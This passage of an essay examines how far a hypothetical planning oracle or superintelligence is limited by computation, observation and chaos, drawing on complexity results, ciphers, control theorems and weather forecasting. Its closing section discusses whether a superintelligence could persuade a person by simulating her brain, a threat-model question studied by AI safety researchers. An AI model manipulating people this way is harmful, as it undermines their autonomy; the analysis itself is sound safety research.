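Both methods run in polynomial time, so knowing that a method does can be of little use to an engineer. The faster method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. In a comparison published in 2006, a careful version of GW was still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Better approximations, machine learning or quantum computers may reduce both the errors and the computing time. But the success with delivery routes doesn't guarantee this, because calculations vary in difficulty by many orders of magnitude.

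Free calculation would therefore help the driver little and the engineer a great deal, since she could screen millions of hypothetical materials overnight. For each one, she would get the band gap of a perfect crystal. The band gap of a real piece of silicon also depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which she would have to measure.

### New algorithms in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems overturned several long-standing expectations about which problems are hard, and some of these results bear on planning. One concerns linear programming, the method for finding the best mix of quantities under simple limits, such as how many loaves and cakes a baker should make from a given amount of flour and oven time. Planning is a problem of this kind when the agent can see what state it is in. The unknowns are the values of each state, and every action available in a state adds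 one constraint.

Computer scientists already had polynomial-time methods for linear programming, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. In November OpenAI released a method without this weakness. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts counts the question of whether such a method exists as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

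The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes, moves along the edges of a many-sided shape from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The conjecture was that a fairly short path always exists, and OpenAI's proof shows that sometimes none does. The textbook version of the simplex method therefore cannot always be fast. Huiberts sees little practical relevance, because the smallest known counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real software doesn't follow the textbook version. She and her colleagues had already proved that the method takes polynomial time if the software first shifts the problem's constraints slightly.

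Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also lists a result closer to planning: a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in two-player games of chance, such as backgammon, where both players see the full state.

These methods help a planner who can list all the states, as in a small stock-control problem, but ordinary software could usually solve such problems already. They will not give anyone perfect backgammon or chess, because their running time is polynomial in the number of states, and a game with a page of rules can have 10^44 states. They also don't help the gardener, who can't see the state of the soil and has to plan over everything she might come to believe about it.

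The problem *3-SAT* can be stated as asking whether any guest list meets every condition in a set, where each condition has at most three parts, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". With n possible guests, there are 2^n lists to try. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

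In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an elementary 18-page proof. OpenAI's algorithm replaces n in the exponent of the running time with a multiple of n × log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. This is still far from polynomial time, and Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that nobody knows whether P equals NP.

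If nothing is hidden or random, software can translate the question "is there a plan of at most fifty steps?" into a list of such conditions. Gwern mentions that programs can solve planning problems with millions of them. The new algorithm doesn't speed these up. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, asked ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's paper and learned that the algorithm tries every combination unless there are more than 10^(10^25) variables. The algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem even in theory. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new bound to be useful. The theorem about chess on large boards also stands, because its proof doesn't use the hypothesis.

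Still, many experts had relied on the hypothesis for 27 years, and it was wrong. So anyone who argues that a machine could never plan something because the problem is too hard should say whether that hardness has been proved or is only expected.

### Mathematics without observation

Proving a theorem requires axioms and paper but no measurements, so mathematics is a good place to see what better thinking achieves by itself. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved within a few months (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). As recently as mid-2025, the headline news was that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad,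 a contest for high-school students.

In an earlier wave, in October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that it had put to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The paper very roughly estimates that each result cost only $100 to $1,000 in computing. Human mathematicians had evidently left much room for progress on problems that many of them had thought about for decades.

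Nobody knows how much more mathematics free calculation would give. The model left about nine in ten of the problems it tried unsolved, and some of those may have no short proof. An exhaustive search for a 1,000-character proof in an alphabet of 100 symbols would have to check 10^2,000 texts, far more than the 10^120 operations that the universe has had time for. A planning oracle would return a proof at once wherever one exists, but a few questions have none. For example, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

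Proofs also don't do much by themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results and didn't expect anyone to use the new, minutely faster Fourier transform soon. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers would find practical uses for some of them. But a theorem helps someone act only if a missing calculation was what stopped them.

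### Ciphers that calculation can and cannot break

One thought experiment imagines a laptop that runs any program at whatever finite speed its owner types in. Suggested uses included breaking codes, proving theorems and simulating the human body. The laptop could break many codes and find any proof of a given length, because its owner can supply everything it needs for these tasks. To simulate a living cell, she would first have to find out what the cell contains, which takes laboratory work. The person who posed the thought experiment had trouble thinking of many interesting things that only such a laptop could do.

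One can calculate exactly where this boundary lies for ciphers. Suppose a spy intercepts an English message encrypted with a modern cipher that uses a 128-bit key. She knows the method but not the key, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3 × 10^38. She can recognise the right key because almost every wrong one turns the intercepted text into nonsense.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how much text this takes. A letter of a 26-letter alphabet could carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1.5. The other 3.2 bits are redundant, and they count against wrong keys. The text therefore determines the key after about

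128 / 3.2 = 40 letters,

a length that cryptographers call the *unicity distance*. With only 20 letters, about 2^64 wrong keys would still produce readable English, and even a planning oracle could not tell which message was real. With 60 letters, the chance that any wrong key does so is about 1 in 2^64.

The spy with 60 letters has all the information she needs to read the message, and the only obstacle is calculation. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible key. Lloyd's ultimate computer would need less than a nanosecond, assuming 1,000 operations per key, and a planning oracle would give her the message immediately.

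Now suppose the sender uses a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message and used only once. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again from A after Z. The spy intercepts XMQVLB. If the key was XTXVJR, the message is ATTACK, and if it was UILRYY, the message is DEFEND. Every other six-letter string also has exactly one key that produces it, and all 308,915,776 keys are equally likely.

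The spy can try every key, but she gets the same list of possible messages whatever text she intercepts. The mutual information between the intercepted text and the message is zero. If she thought an attack was 70% likely before she read the text, she should still think so afterwards, and even an oracle couldn't improve that estimate. A longer message doesn't help, because each new letter is encrypted with a new random letter of key.

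If the sender uses the same pad twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between two English messages. With enough text, she can usually use the redundancy of English to recover both.

She can also try to get the key another way, and if one exists, the oracle's plan will include it. For example, a spy who photographs the pad can then decrypt the message by hand. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency gets around strong ciphers by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping cables, and stealing keys through break-ins.

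## How much control a bit of observation buys

The spy with the one-time pad only wanted to read a message, but agents that want to change something also have to overcome uncertainty. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved a limit on how much uncertainty an agent can remove with a given amount of observation.

Suppose a lamp in a closed cupboard is equally likely to be on or off, and a button outside toggles it. A woman wants the lamp off. If she decides whether to press the button without looking inside, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy stays at 1 bit. If she opens the door first, she gets one bit of information and presses the button only if the lamp is on, which reduces the entropy to zero. Touchette and Lloyd used the same example in the form of a logic gate.

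If there is also a master switch that turns the lamp off whatever its state, she doesn't need to look. Using it is a *blind policy*, one whose actions don't depend on the state of the environment. Earplugs are a blind way to get some quiet, because they do the same thing whatever the noise. Noise-cancelling headphones follow a *sighted policy*. They pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and produce an inverted wave that cancels it.

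### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Let X be the state of a system before the agent acts, A her action, and Y the state afterwards. The theorem limits how much entropy she can remove:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

Here B is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution, and I(X; A) is the mutual information between the woman's action and the initial state. If the lamp has only the button, B is zero, so she needs one bit of information to remove the lamp's one bit of entropy. With the master switch, B is one bit, so she needs none.

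The proof treats a sighted agent as a team of blind ones, an idea that Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, spell out. Take all the cases in which the woman presses the button. Within this group she does the same thing every time, just as a blind agent would. Looking has only changed which states belong to the group. So in the cases where she takes any particular action, she cannot remove more than B bits on average. Averaging over all her actions gives

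H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B,

where H(X | A) is the average entropy of the initial state for someone who knows which action she took. Since I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A), adding it to both sides gives

H(X) − H(Y | A) ≤ B + I(X; A).

On average, knowing her action doesn't increase uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), and the theorem follows.

James Clerk Maxwell's demon shows how much information an agent can need to control a physical system. The demon guards a tiny door between the two halves of a container of gas and opens it only for molecules flying to the right, until all of them are on that side. Each molecule was equally likely to be in either half, so the demon has to remove one bit of uncertainty per molecule, which takes at least one bit of information about each. A litre of air has about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording one bit for each would fill about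 three billion one-terabyte drives.

A piston can push all the air in a box into one half without anyone observing a single molecule. This blind policy requires work and produces waste heat. How much an agent needs to observe therefore depends on what it can do. An agent that can only open and close a door between the halves needs far more information than one with a piston.

### A guessing game with five bits

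A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings, each equally likely. A player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs its secret string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

If she has to play blind, entering 00000 achieves nothing, because the output is then always the secret string. Entering 11111 is slightly better. The output is 00000 if the secret was either 00000 or 11111, which has a chance of 2/32, and each of the other 30 strings still has a chance of 1/32. The final entropy is

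(2/32) × log₂ 16 + (30/32) × log₂ 32 = 4.94 bits.

A player who can see the first digit copies it and guesses 1 for the rest, which doubles her chance of a match. Each further digit she sees doubles it again.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 |
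| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.00 |

Seeing the first digit removes less than a tenth of a bit, and seeing the fifth removes 2.83 bits. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total, not the gain from each step. B is one bit in this game. A blind player reaches it when the secret is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, because entering 11111 gives 00000 every time. The theorem therefore allows a player who has seen all five digits to remove up to six bits, and she removes five.

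The theorem also gives a lower bound on how much an agent knew. If she reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, she must have used at least 1.17 bits of information about the secret. This bound is weak, since the player in the table who does this well has seen four digits. A better test is to give her only secrets that end in 1. She then matches every time and removes all four bits of the initial entropy, so she must have had at least three bits of information.

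B has to cover every starting distribution, even though the player faces only one, because the theorem would be false if it compared her with a blind player who has the same start. Suppose that after a wrong guess the computer outputs one of the 31 other strings at random, and that the secret is equally likely to be 10101 or 01010. A blind player is wrong half the time, which leaves a final entropy of 3.48 bits, while a player who sees one digit is always right and leaves none. One bit of observation therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits. B is zero in this version, because a blind policy does best when it starts from a secret it is sure of and keeps the output certain. The sighted player removes one bit of entropy with one bit of information, which is exactly the theorem's limit.

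### Wentworth's conjecture and the 50-bit password

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked a similar question but measured control differently. Suppose someone gives an agent a random goal, the agent acts, and a stranger then sees only the outcome. Wentworth defined the agent's "bits of optimization" as the most bits the stranger could learn about the goal from the outcome, across all the ways the agent could act. An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes on request has three bits.

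The lamp works the same way under this measure. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the woman should turn the lamp on or off. The lamp's final state reveals her instructions completely if she can look and not at all if she can't, so one bit of observation has added one bit of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that N extra bits of observation can never add more than N bits of optimisation.

The conjecture is false. A counterexample is a machine with a random 50-bit password. The user enters a guess at the password and a million-bit message. The machine displays the message if the guess is right and zeros if it is wrong. Someone who knows the password can make the machine display any message she likes, which is a million bits of optimisation. Someone who doesn't know it has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so she gets only about a billionth of a bit on average. Knowing the password therefore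 adds 20,000 bits of optimisation for every bit of its length.

Observing a single bit can greatly increase an agent's control. If the machine displays a million-bit message only when the last digit matches a hidden coin, a user who can't see the coin will have half her messages fail. Seeing it would let her convey about half a million more bits, roughly doubling the total.

There is also a limit on how much such knowledge can multiply an agent's average gain. Suppose a safe contains £1 million, its four-digit code is random, and a burglar has one try. She gets £100 on average without the code and £1 million with it, which is 10,000 times as much. No observation with 10,000 possible values could multiply her gain by more, because without it she could guess what she would have observed and be right one time in 10,000. This argument assumes that a wrong guess costs nothing. If it costs £200,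 she would lose about £100 on average by trying without the code, so she should leave the safe alone and get nothing. The code would still get her £1 million, so no fixed multiple limits the improvement.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Suppose the machine has a memory of a million random bits, which the user can overwrite by entering a random 50-bit password. The password and the memory together have an entropy of 1,000,050 bits. A user who knows the password can fill the memory with zeros, which removes a million bits of entropy using 50 bits of information.

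The Touchette-Lloyd theorem still holds, because B is a million bits here. The blind policy in the comparison can start from any distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be a particular string, so it can enter that string without looking and clear the memory. The theorem's limit is therefore 1,000,050 bits, and the user stays below it. But this limit is little help in estimating how well she would do without the password.

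The two measures also differ in that entropy measures how predictable the final state is, while Wentworth's measure counts how much choice the agent has over it. A reset button that fills the memory with zeros removes a million bits of entropy, but its user can only choose whether to press it, so the result contains at most one bit of information about what she wanted.

Replacing entropy with average payoff in the theorem doesn't repair the conjecture either. If the comparison allows any starting distribution, it includes a safe whose code is certain to be 0000. A blind burglar who enters 0000 gets the whole £1 million, and no amount of observation can improve on that, so the theorem would be true but would not limit anything of interest.

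### Locks on a tape of bits

dr_s didn't find the password example satisfying, because it depends on a lock that somebody has built. If the world in general worked like that, it would have magic, and anyone who learned the right short formula could do almost anything. He set out to refute the example with a simple model of a whole world. He concluded that the example was right, but that it works only under certain conditions.

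His model world is a tape of N bits. The agent can read one region of the tape and write to another, and it wants a third region to end up with particular contents. Fixed rules then act on the tape repeatedly. They have to be reversible, because the microscopic laws of physics don't destroy information. A rule may swap two bits, but it may not copy one over the other, since that would erase the old value.

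A basic operation of this kind is the *Fredkin gate*, which swaps two bits if a third bit is 1. Three of these gates make a small lock that swaps two bits if two others, the key and the code, match. The lock also needs two spare bits that start as 0 and 1. The first gate swaps the spare bits if the key is 1, and the second gate swaps them if the code is 1. The second spare bit is now 1 exactly when the key and the code match, and if it is 1, the third gate swaps the agent's bit into the target region. Afterwards the spare bits, which dr_s calls fuel, depend on the key and the code, so the agent can't rely on them for another lock without resetting them.

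To use the lock, the agent has to know that it exists and how it works. On a tape of a million bits, writing down the position of one bit takes 20 bits, and each gate involves three positions. Describing the three gates therefore takes 180 bits, so the agent needs a lot of knowledge to move a single bit.

An agent gets more control per bit of knowledge from a larger lock if the lock's rules are regular. Suppose a gate that compares two bits and swaps two others takes 80 bits to describe. A lock with 1,000 such gates, each swapping a different pair, takes 80,000 bits to describe gate by gate. If the pairs lie side by side, "do the same for the next 999" shortens this to about 90 bits. The laws of nature are extremely regular in this sense, because they are the same everywhere and at all times. A chemist who knows which catalyst makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen can use this fact in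 every factory on Earth. Each factory still has to check that its tanks hold the right gases, so the amount people need to know about the *state* of the world grows with the output, even though the law stays the same length.

One reader objected that a switch that opens many doors gives its user only one bit of control, because whoever wired up the doors had already arranged for them to open together. That is true of a single switch, but dr_s's agent has a separate switch for every door, and the password lets it set each one as it likes, though the reader is right that the agent didn't create this power. Another reader similarly argued that stealing a rich player's account in an online game is of little use to a thief who doesn't know how the game works.

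Knowledge of the rules matters even to an agent that can see the whole state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, studied environments with n states and m actions, assuming that every possible set of rules was equally likely. They proved that an optimal policy then carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the rules, for any goal whose reward is not the same everywhere. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10 (about a million) possible policies, each equally likely to be the best before the rules are known, so identifying the best one takes 20 bits of information that a planning oracle cannot get by thinking.

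If the agent knows only some of the rules, it gradually loses control. dr_s supposed that a share u of the operations is unknown to the agent, and that each of these changes one bit somewhere on the tape. If the agent is keeping track of n bits, an unknown operation hits one of them with probability n/N. After t operations, the number of bits it can still rely on is

n(t) = n(0) × e^(−ut/N).

On a tape of a million bits with 1% of the operations unknown, half of the agent's bits are spoiled after about 69 million operations. If 10% are unknown, this takes only 6.9 million. Operations the agent understands can also spoil its bits by mixing them with others it hasn't observed, much as chaos does in the physical world.

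### The moth trap

A moth trap exploits a response that nobody designed for the purpose. Male moths fly towards the scent that females give off, so the trap is made of folded cardboard coated with glue and a synthetic copy of that scent. The males get stuck, and the remaining females have few mates and lay few fertile eggs. Within a few months, most of the moths in the house are gone.

Suppose there are 30 male moths in the house and each could be in any of 1,000 places. Each moth's position then has an entropy of about 10 bits, or 300 bits in all. Someone with a fly swatter has to locate each moth before hitting it. The trap works without any of this information, because each moth uses its own antennae to find the trap and ends up on the glue almost regardless of where it started. Setting the trap is therefore a blind policy in the sense of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem.

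The owner of the trap uses knowledge of the rules, namely which molecule attracts this species. The same few facts work in every house with these moths, and they also make the trap precise. Heating the house to several hundred degrees would also kill the moths without anyone knowing where they are, but it would destroy everything else too.

The trap works because moths already had an instinct that a cheap chemical can set off. The bolas spider *Mastophora hutchinsoni* exploits the same instinct, catching moths by imitating the scent. A trap designer, however intelligent, can use such a weakness only if it exists, and it may not last. After people had used sugar as bait for long enough, some cockroaches evolved to find it bitter. If enough moths met enough traps, the males that ignored the synthetic scent would leave the most offspring, and the designer would need to find another weakness.

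### From entropy to goals

An agent can reduce entropy and still fail at its task. If the woman with the lamp mixes up her instructions and presses the button only when the lamp is off, she removes a full bit of entropy but always leaves the lamp on instead of off. Touchette and Lloyd present reducing entropy as only part of what control requires.

A theorem from 2026 extends their result to agents with a chosen goal. In the simplest case, the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. For each possible starting state of the environment, let p be the chance that the agent reaches the goal. Its penalty for that state is log₂(1/p), which is zero for certain success, one bit for a chance of one half, and infinite for certain failure. Its overall penalty is the average over the starting states. According to the theorem, an agent can beat the best blind policy by at most the mutual information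 between its action and the state, plus a correction term. The correction is zero if the agent always reaches its goal.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a man wants to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. He can take the umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. If he can't find out about the weather, the best he can do under this penalty is toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. This gives him a one-half chance of being right in either weather, and a penalty of one bit. Always taking the umbrella would fail on every dry day, so the penalty would be infinite. A man who always chooses correctly has no penalty, so his choices must contain at least one bit of information about the weather, and looking out of the window gives him exactly one bit.

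The older theorem gives no useful limit here. Staying at home is a blind policy that predictably results in failure. Because the result is perfectly predictable, B is already as large as the whole uncertainty about the weather, and the theorem doesn't rule out that a man who is always properly equipped has no information at all. The new theorem avoids this problem because guaranteed failure doesn't count as an achievement. It also compares the agent with a blind policy that faces the same starting odds, and a simple procedure can be used to calculate how well such a policy can do.

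A goal can also be a spread of outcomes instead of a single one. A poker player with a fairly strong hand may do best to raise, call and fold with particular frequencies, because opponents would learn to exploit her if she always played it the same way. The general version of the penalty measures how far the agent's results are from the spread it wants. An agent with such a goal may not want to reduce entropy.

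The new measure also helps explain the password example. A user guessing blindly has a 1 in 2^50 chance of getting in, which is a penalty of 50 bits. Knowing the password gives the user 50 bits of information and reduces the penalty to zero. By this measure, each bit of information provides one bit of control, at least for agents that always succeed. The penalty doesn't measure the value of success, so it is the same whether the password opens a diary or a bank.

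### Large effects from little information

Sometimes an agent can control an outcome without any information about the current state. Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that for any number m there are environments in which an agent has m bits of control over the outcome while learning nothing about the previous state. The agent can overwrite the old state, as a decorator can paint a wall any colour without knowing its present one. Conversely, an agent may know every hidden bit but be unable to change any of them, like an astronomer who can predict a comet's return to the minute but can't delay it.

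Csaky also found a limit for an agent that observes and acts through the same narrow connection. If at most b bits pass between the agent and its environment, the information that shapes its actions plus its influence on what it later observes cannot exceed b bits. For example, if someone operates a distant machine over a link that carries 1,000 bits and uses 900 of them to learn about its surroundings, at most 100 are left for influencing what happens there.

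Overwriting doesn't work when the goal is to keep part of what is there. A decorator can cover dirt, but a restorer repairing a damaged painting has to find out what lies under the dirt. Many of the things people want from a very capable agent are more like restoration. For example, a doctor needs to know where a tumour is to remove it and leave the patient alive.

A planning oracle would make the best possible use of each bit of observation, but it cannot remove uncertainty that its owner could not remove by observing or by acting blindly. If she doesn't have the code to the safe and has no other way in, the best possible plan opens it one time in 10,000. If she can buy the code, it is worth up to £999,900 to her, though it contains only 13.3 bits. The oracle would also find any weakness that can be deduced from what she already knows, including ones that everybody else has missed. But it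 could not design a gas that kills only people called Mark, because nothing in the human body makes a gas's effect depend on a person's name.

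## Predictions that no planner can make

A restorer can look under the dirt before she touches a painting, but many plans depend on things that have not happened yet. A planning oracle can work out the future only from what its owner knows about the present, and in some systems that knowledge goes out of date quickly. *Chaos* is behaviour in which small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. If the uncertainty about a chaotic system is δ(0) at the start, then after a time t it is roughly

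δ(t) = δ(0) × e^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. The growth stops once the uncertainty is as large as the system's whole range, and by then a forecast is no better than a guess based on long-run averages.

Suppose a forecast is useful until the uncertainty reaches some tolerance Δ. Solving the formula for the time gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ(0)).

The useful length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount of time, ln 10 / λ, or about 3.3 doubling times. If uncertainty doubles every day, a tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 days, and adding thirty days would take about a billion times the precision. Each extra bit of precision adds one doubling time. Greater precision can be hard to gain. When it comes from averaging readings, the random error falls only with the square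 root of their number, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many readings.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts analyzed a simplified pinball table. Three discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player wants the ball to bounce between the discs for as long as possible.

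Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, heading for the same disc. Seen from the centre of the disc, the points where they hit it differ by an angle of at least d/R. Each ball's change of direction depends on twice this angle, so the two paths leave the disc at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

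L × 2d/R = 5d.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should hit the middle of the next disc may miss it completely.

Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would let them predict fewer than nine more, because each tenfold improvement adds only about one and a half bounces.

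Heninger took an atom's width as the limit of precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less definite. But for an 80-gram steel ball rolling at a metre per second, the principle would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. That is ten million times finer than an atom's width, yet it raises the limit on prediction only from 12 bounces to about 22.

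### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasters estimate the current state of the atmosphere from satellite, balloon and ground station measurements, then use a computer model to predict how it will change. Textbooks often say the limit for such forecasts is about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days.

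In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a more worrying reason for a limit. Small eddies in the air change faster than large weather systems, so uncertainty about them grows faster too, and it then spreads to larger and larger scales. Suppose it takes five days to spread from systems 1,000 km across to systems 2,000 km across, and that each halving of the size cuts this time to 63%, a ratio that comes from a standard theory of turbulence. Uncertainty that starts in the tiniest eddies then reaches the 2,000-km systems after

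5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 13.5 days.

In Lorenz's argument, even near-perfect measurement cannot extend a weather forecast past a fixed limit, whereas in pinball more precision always extends the prediction at least a little. An agent that measured everything larger than a kilometre perfectly could already forecast to within about two hours of that limit. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that affect the limit's exact length.

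Modern simulations give similar answers. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang, Kerry Emanuel and colleagues put the horizon at around two weeks, Penn State reported. Forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are currently useful for about ten days. Zhang's team estimated that cutting the error in the starting state to a tenth would extend this by up to five days, which implies that errors double about every day and a half. Other simulations give 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 in the tropics.

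### Hindsight and the missing butterfly

GraphCast is an AI forecasting model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. Vonich and Hakim used it to find out how long a forecast could stay useful if it began from the best possible starting state. For 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, but they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases they used 32 days of later weather to adjust the starting state, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

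A planning oracle could not repeat this, because Vonich and Hakim found their starting states using the weather that later occurred, and nobody knows how to find such states in advance. Each state also contains roughly ten million numbers that the researchers could adjust, so some of the changes may have offset GraphCast's own errors instead of making the starting state more accurate.

Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of the difference is because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data.

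A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), kept the original starting states and adjusted GraphCast itself. The forecasts improved by about as much, so a better match with the weather doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The changes that passed are more likely to be real corrections, although the test with Pangu-Weather also relied on hindsight.

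AI models may also be the wrong tool for finding how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances grow rapidly in areas such as thunderstorms and affect even planet-sized patterns after about two weeks. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid early growth, and in others it came only from numerical noise in the computer. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that generate a range of possible forecasts, but only from a single starting date in June 2021. Errors spread to larger scales as expected, but the models struggled to reproduce the fast initial growth of the smallest errors.

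A model without the butterfly effect cannot show how much that effect limits real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not another run of the same model, so small disturbances may affect large weather patterns only weakly. They may be right, but the doubts about hindsight make it hard to tell.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why AI weather models are accurate and why they lack the butterfly effect. The weather records used for training leave out small, fast changes, so the models learn how these changes affect large weather systems on average, but not how errors grow from them. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version that steps forward one hour at a time showed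 something close to the effect and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. However, the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can add error, so the missing detail may not explain the whole difference.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on a set of Lorenz's equations, where they knew the exact rules, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on frequent records of all the variables behaved much more like the equations than models trained only on occasional records of the slow variables, but they predicted the slow variables about seven times worse. Leaving out detail can therefore improve a forecast, but a planning oracle would already use whichever description predicts best.

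The two-week limit applies to the weather on a particular day, but averages can stay predictable for longer. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model's forecasts for five to six weeks ahead beat those of the leading European physics-based system on several measures. A farmer cannot learn from such a forecast whether it will rain on a particular Tuesday next month, but she may learn that the month is likely to be dry.

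### An extra day of hurricane warning

Forecasters can still improve a great deal before they reach these limits. In August 2026 a paper in *Nature* described a hurricane model from Google DeepMind whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes as an extra day of warning. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the company's model has predicted storms' paths better than the official US forecasts for two consecutive seasons. By early September 2026, it was up to 30% more accurate five days ahead.

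An extra day of warning can be enough to evacuate a hospital or move boats inland. If errors double every day and a half, the logarithmic formula implies that gaining a day through better measurement alone would require cutting the initial error by more than a third. A better model can extend the forecast using observations that forecasters already have. Nobody knows how many more days a perfect model would add, but hurricane forecasting clearly had some room to improve.

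### Predicting a person

Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos puts a low limit on some skills, because those skills depend on predictions that no intelligence could make. They tentatively apply this to predicting people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the typical timescale of this chaos at less than a second. Where chaos affects what a person does, even the most exact physical copy of her brain would soon behave differently from the original, so a superintelligence could not persuade her by simulating her reaction to a thousand sentences and picking the one that worked best.

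Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for this reason. They also say nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain, or whether it amplifies uncertainty up from the scale of atoms.

Much of what people do is predictable without modeling their neurons. A commuter who has caught the 8:15 train every weekday for years will probably catch it tomorrow. AI Impacts accepts this and notes that people predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place. Con artists do the same, and persuasion experiments with AI systems don't involve simulating anyone's brain. The argument from chaos rules out only persuasion that relies on such a simulation, which a capable agent probably wouldn't choose.

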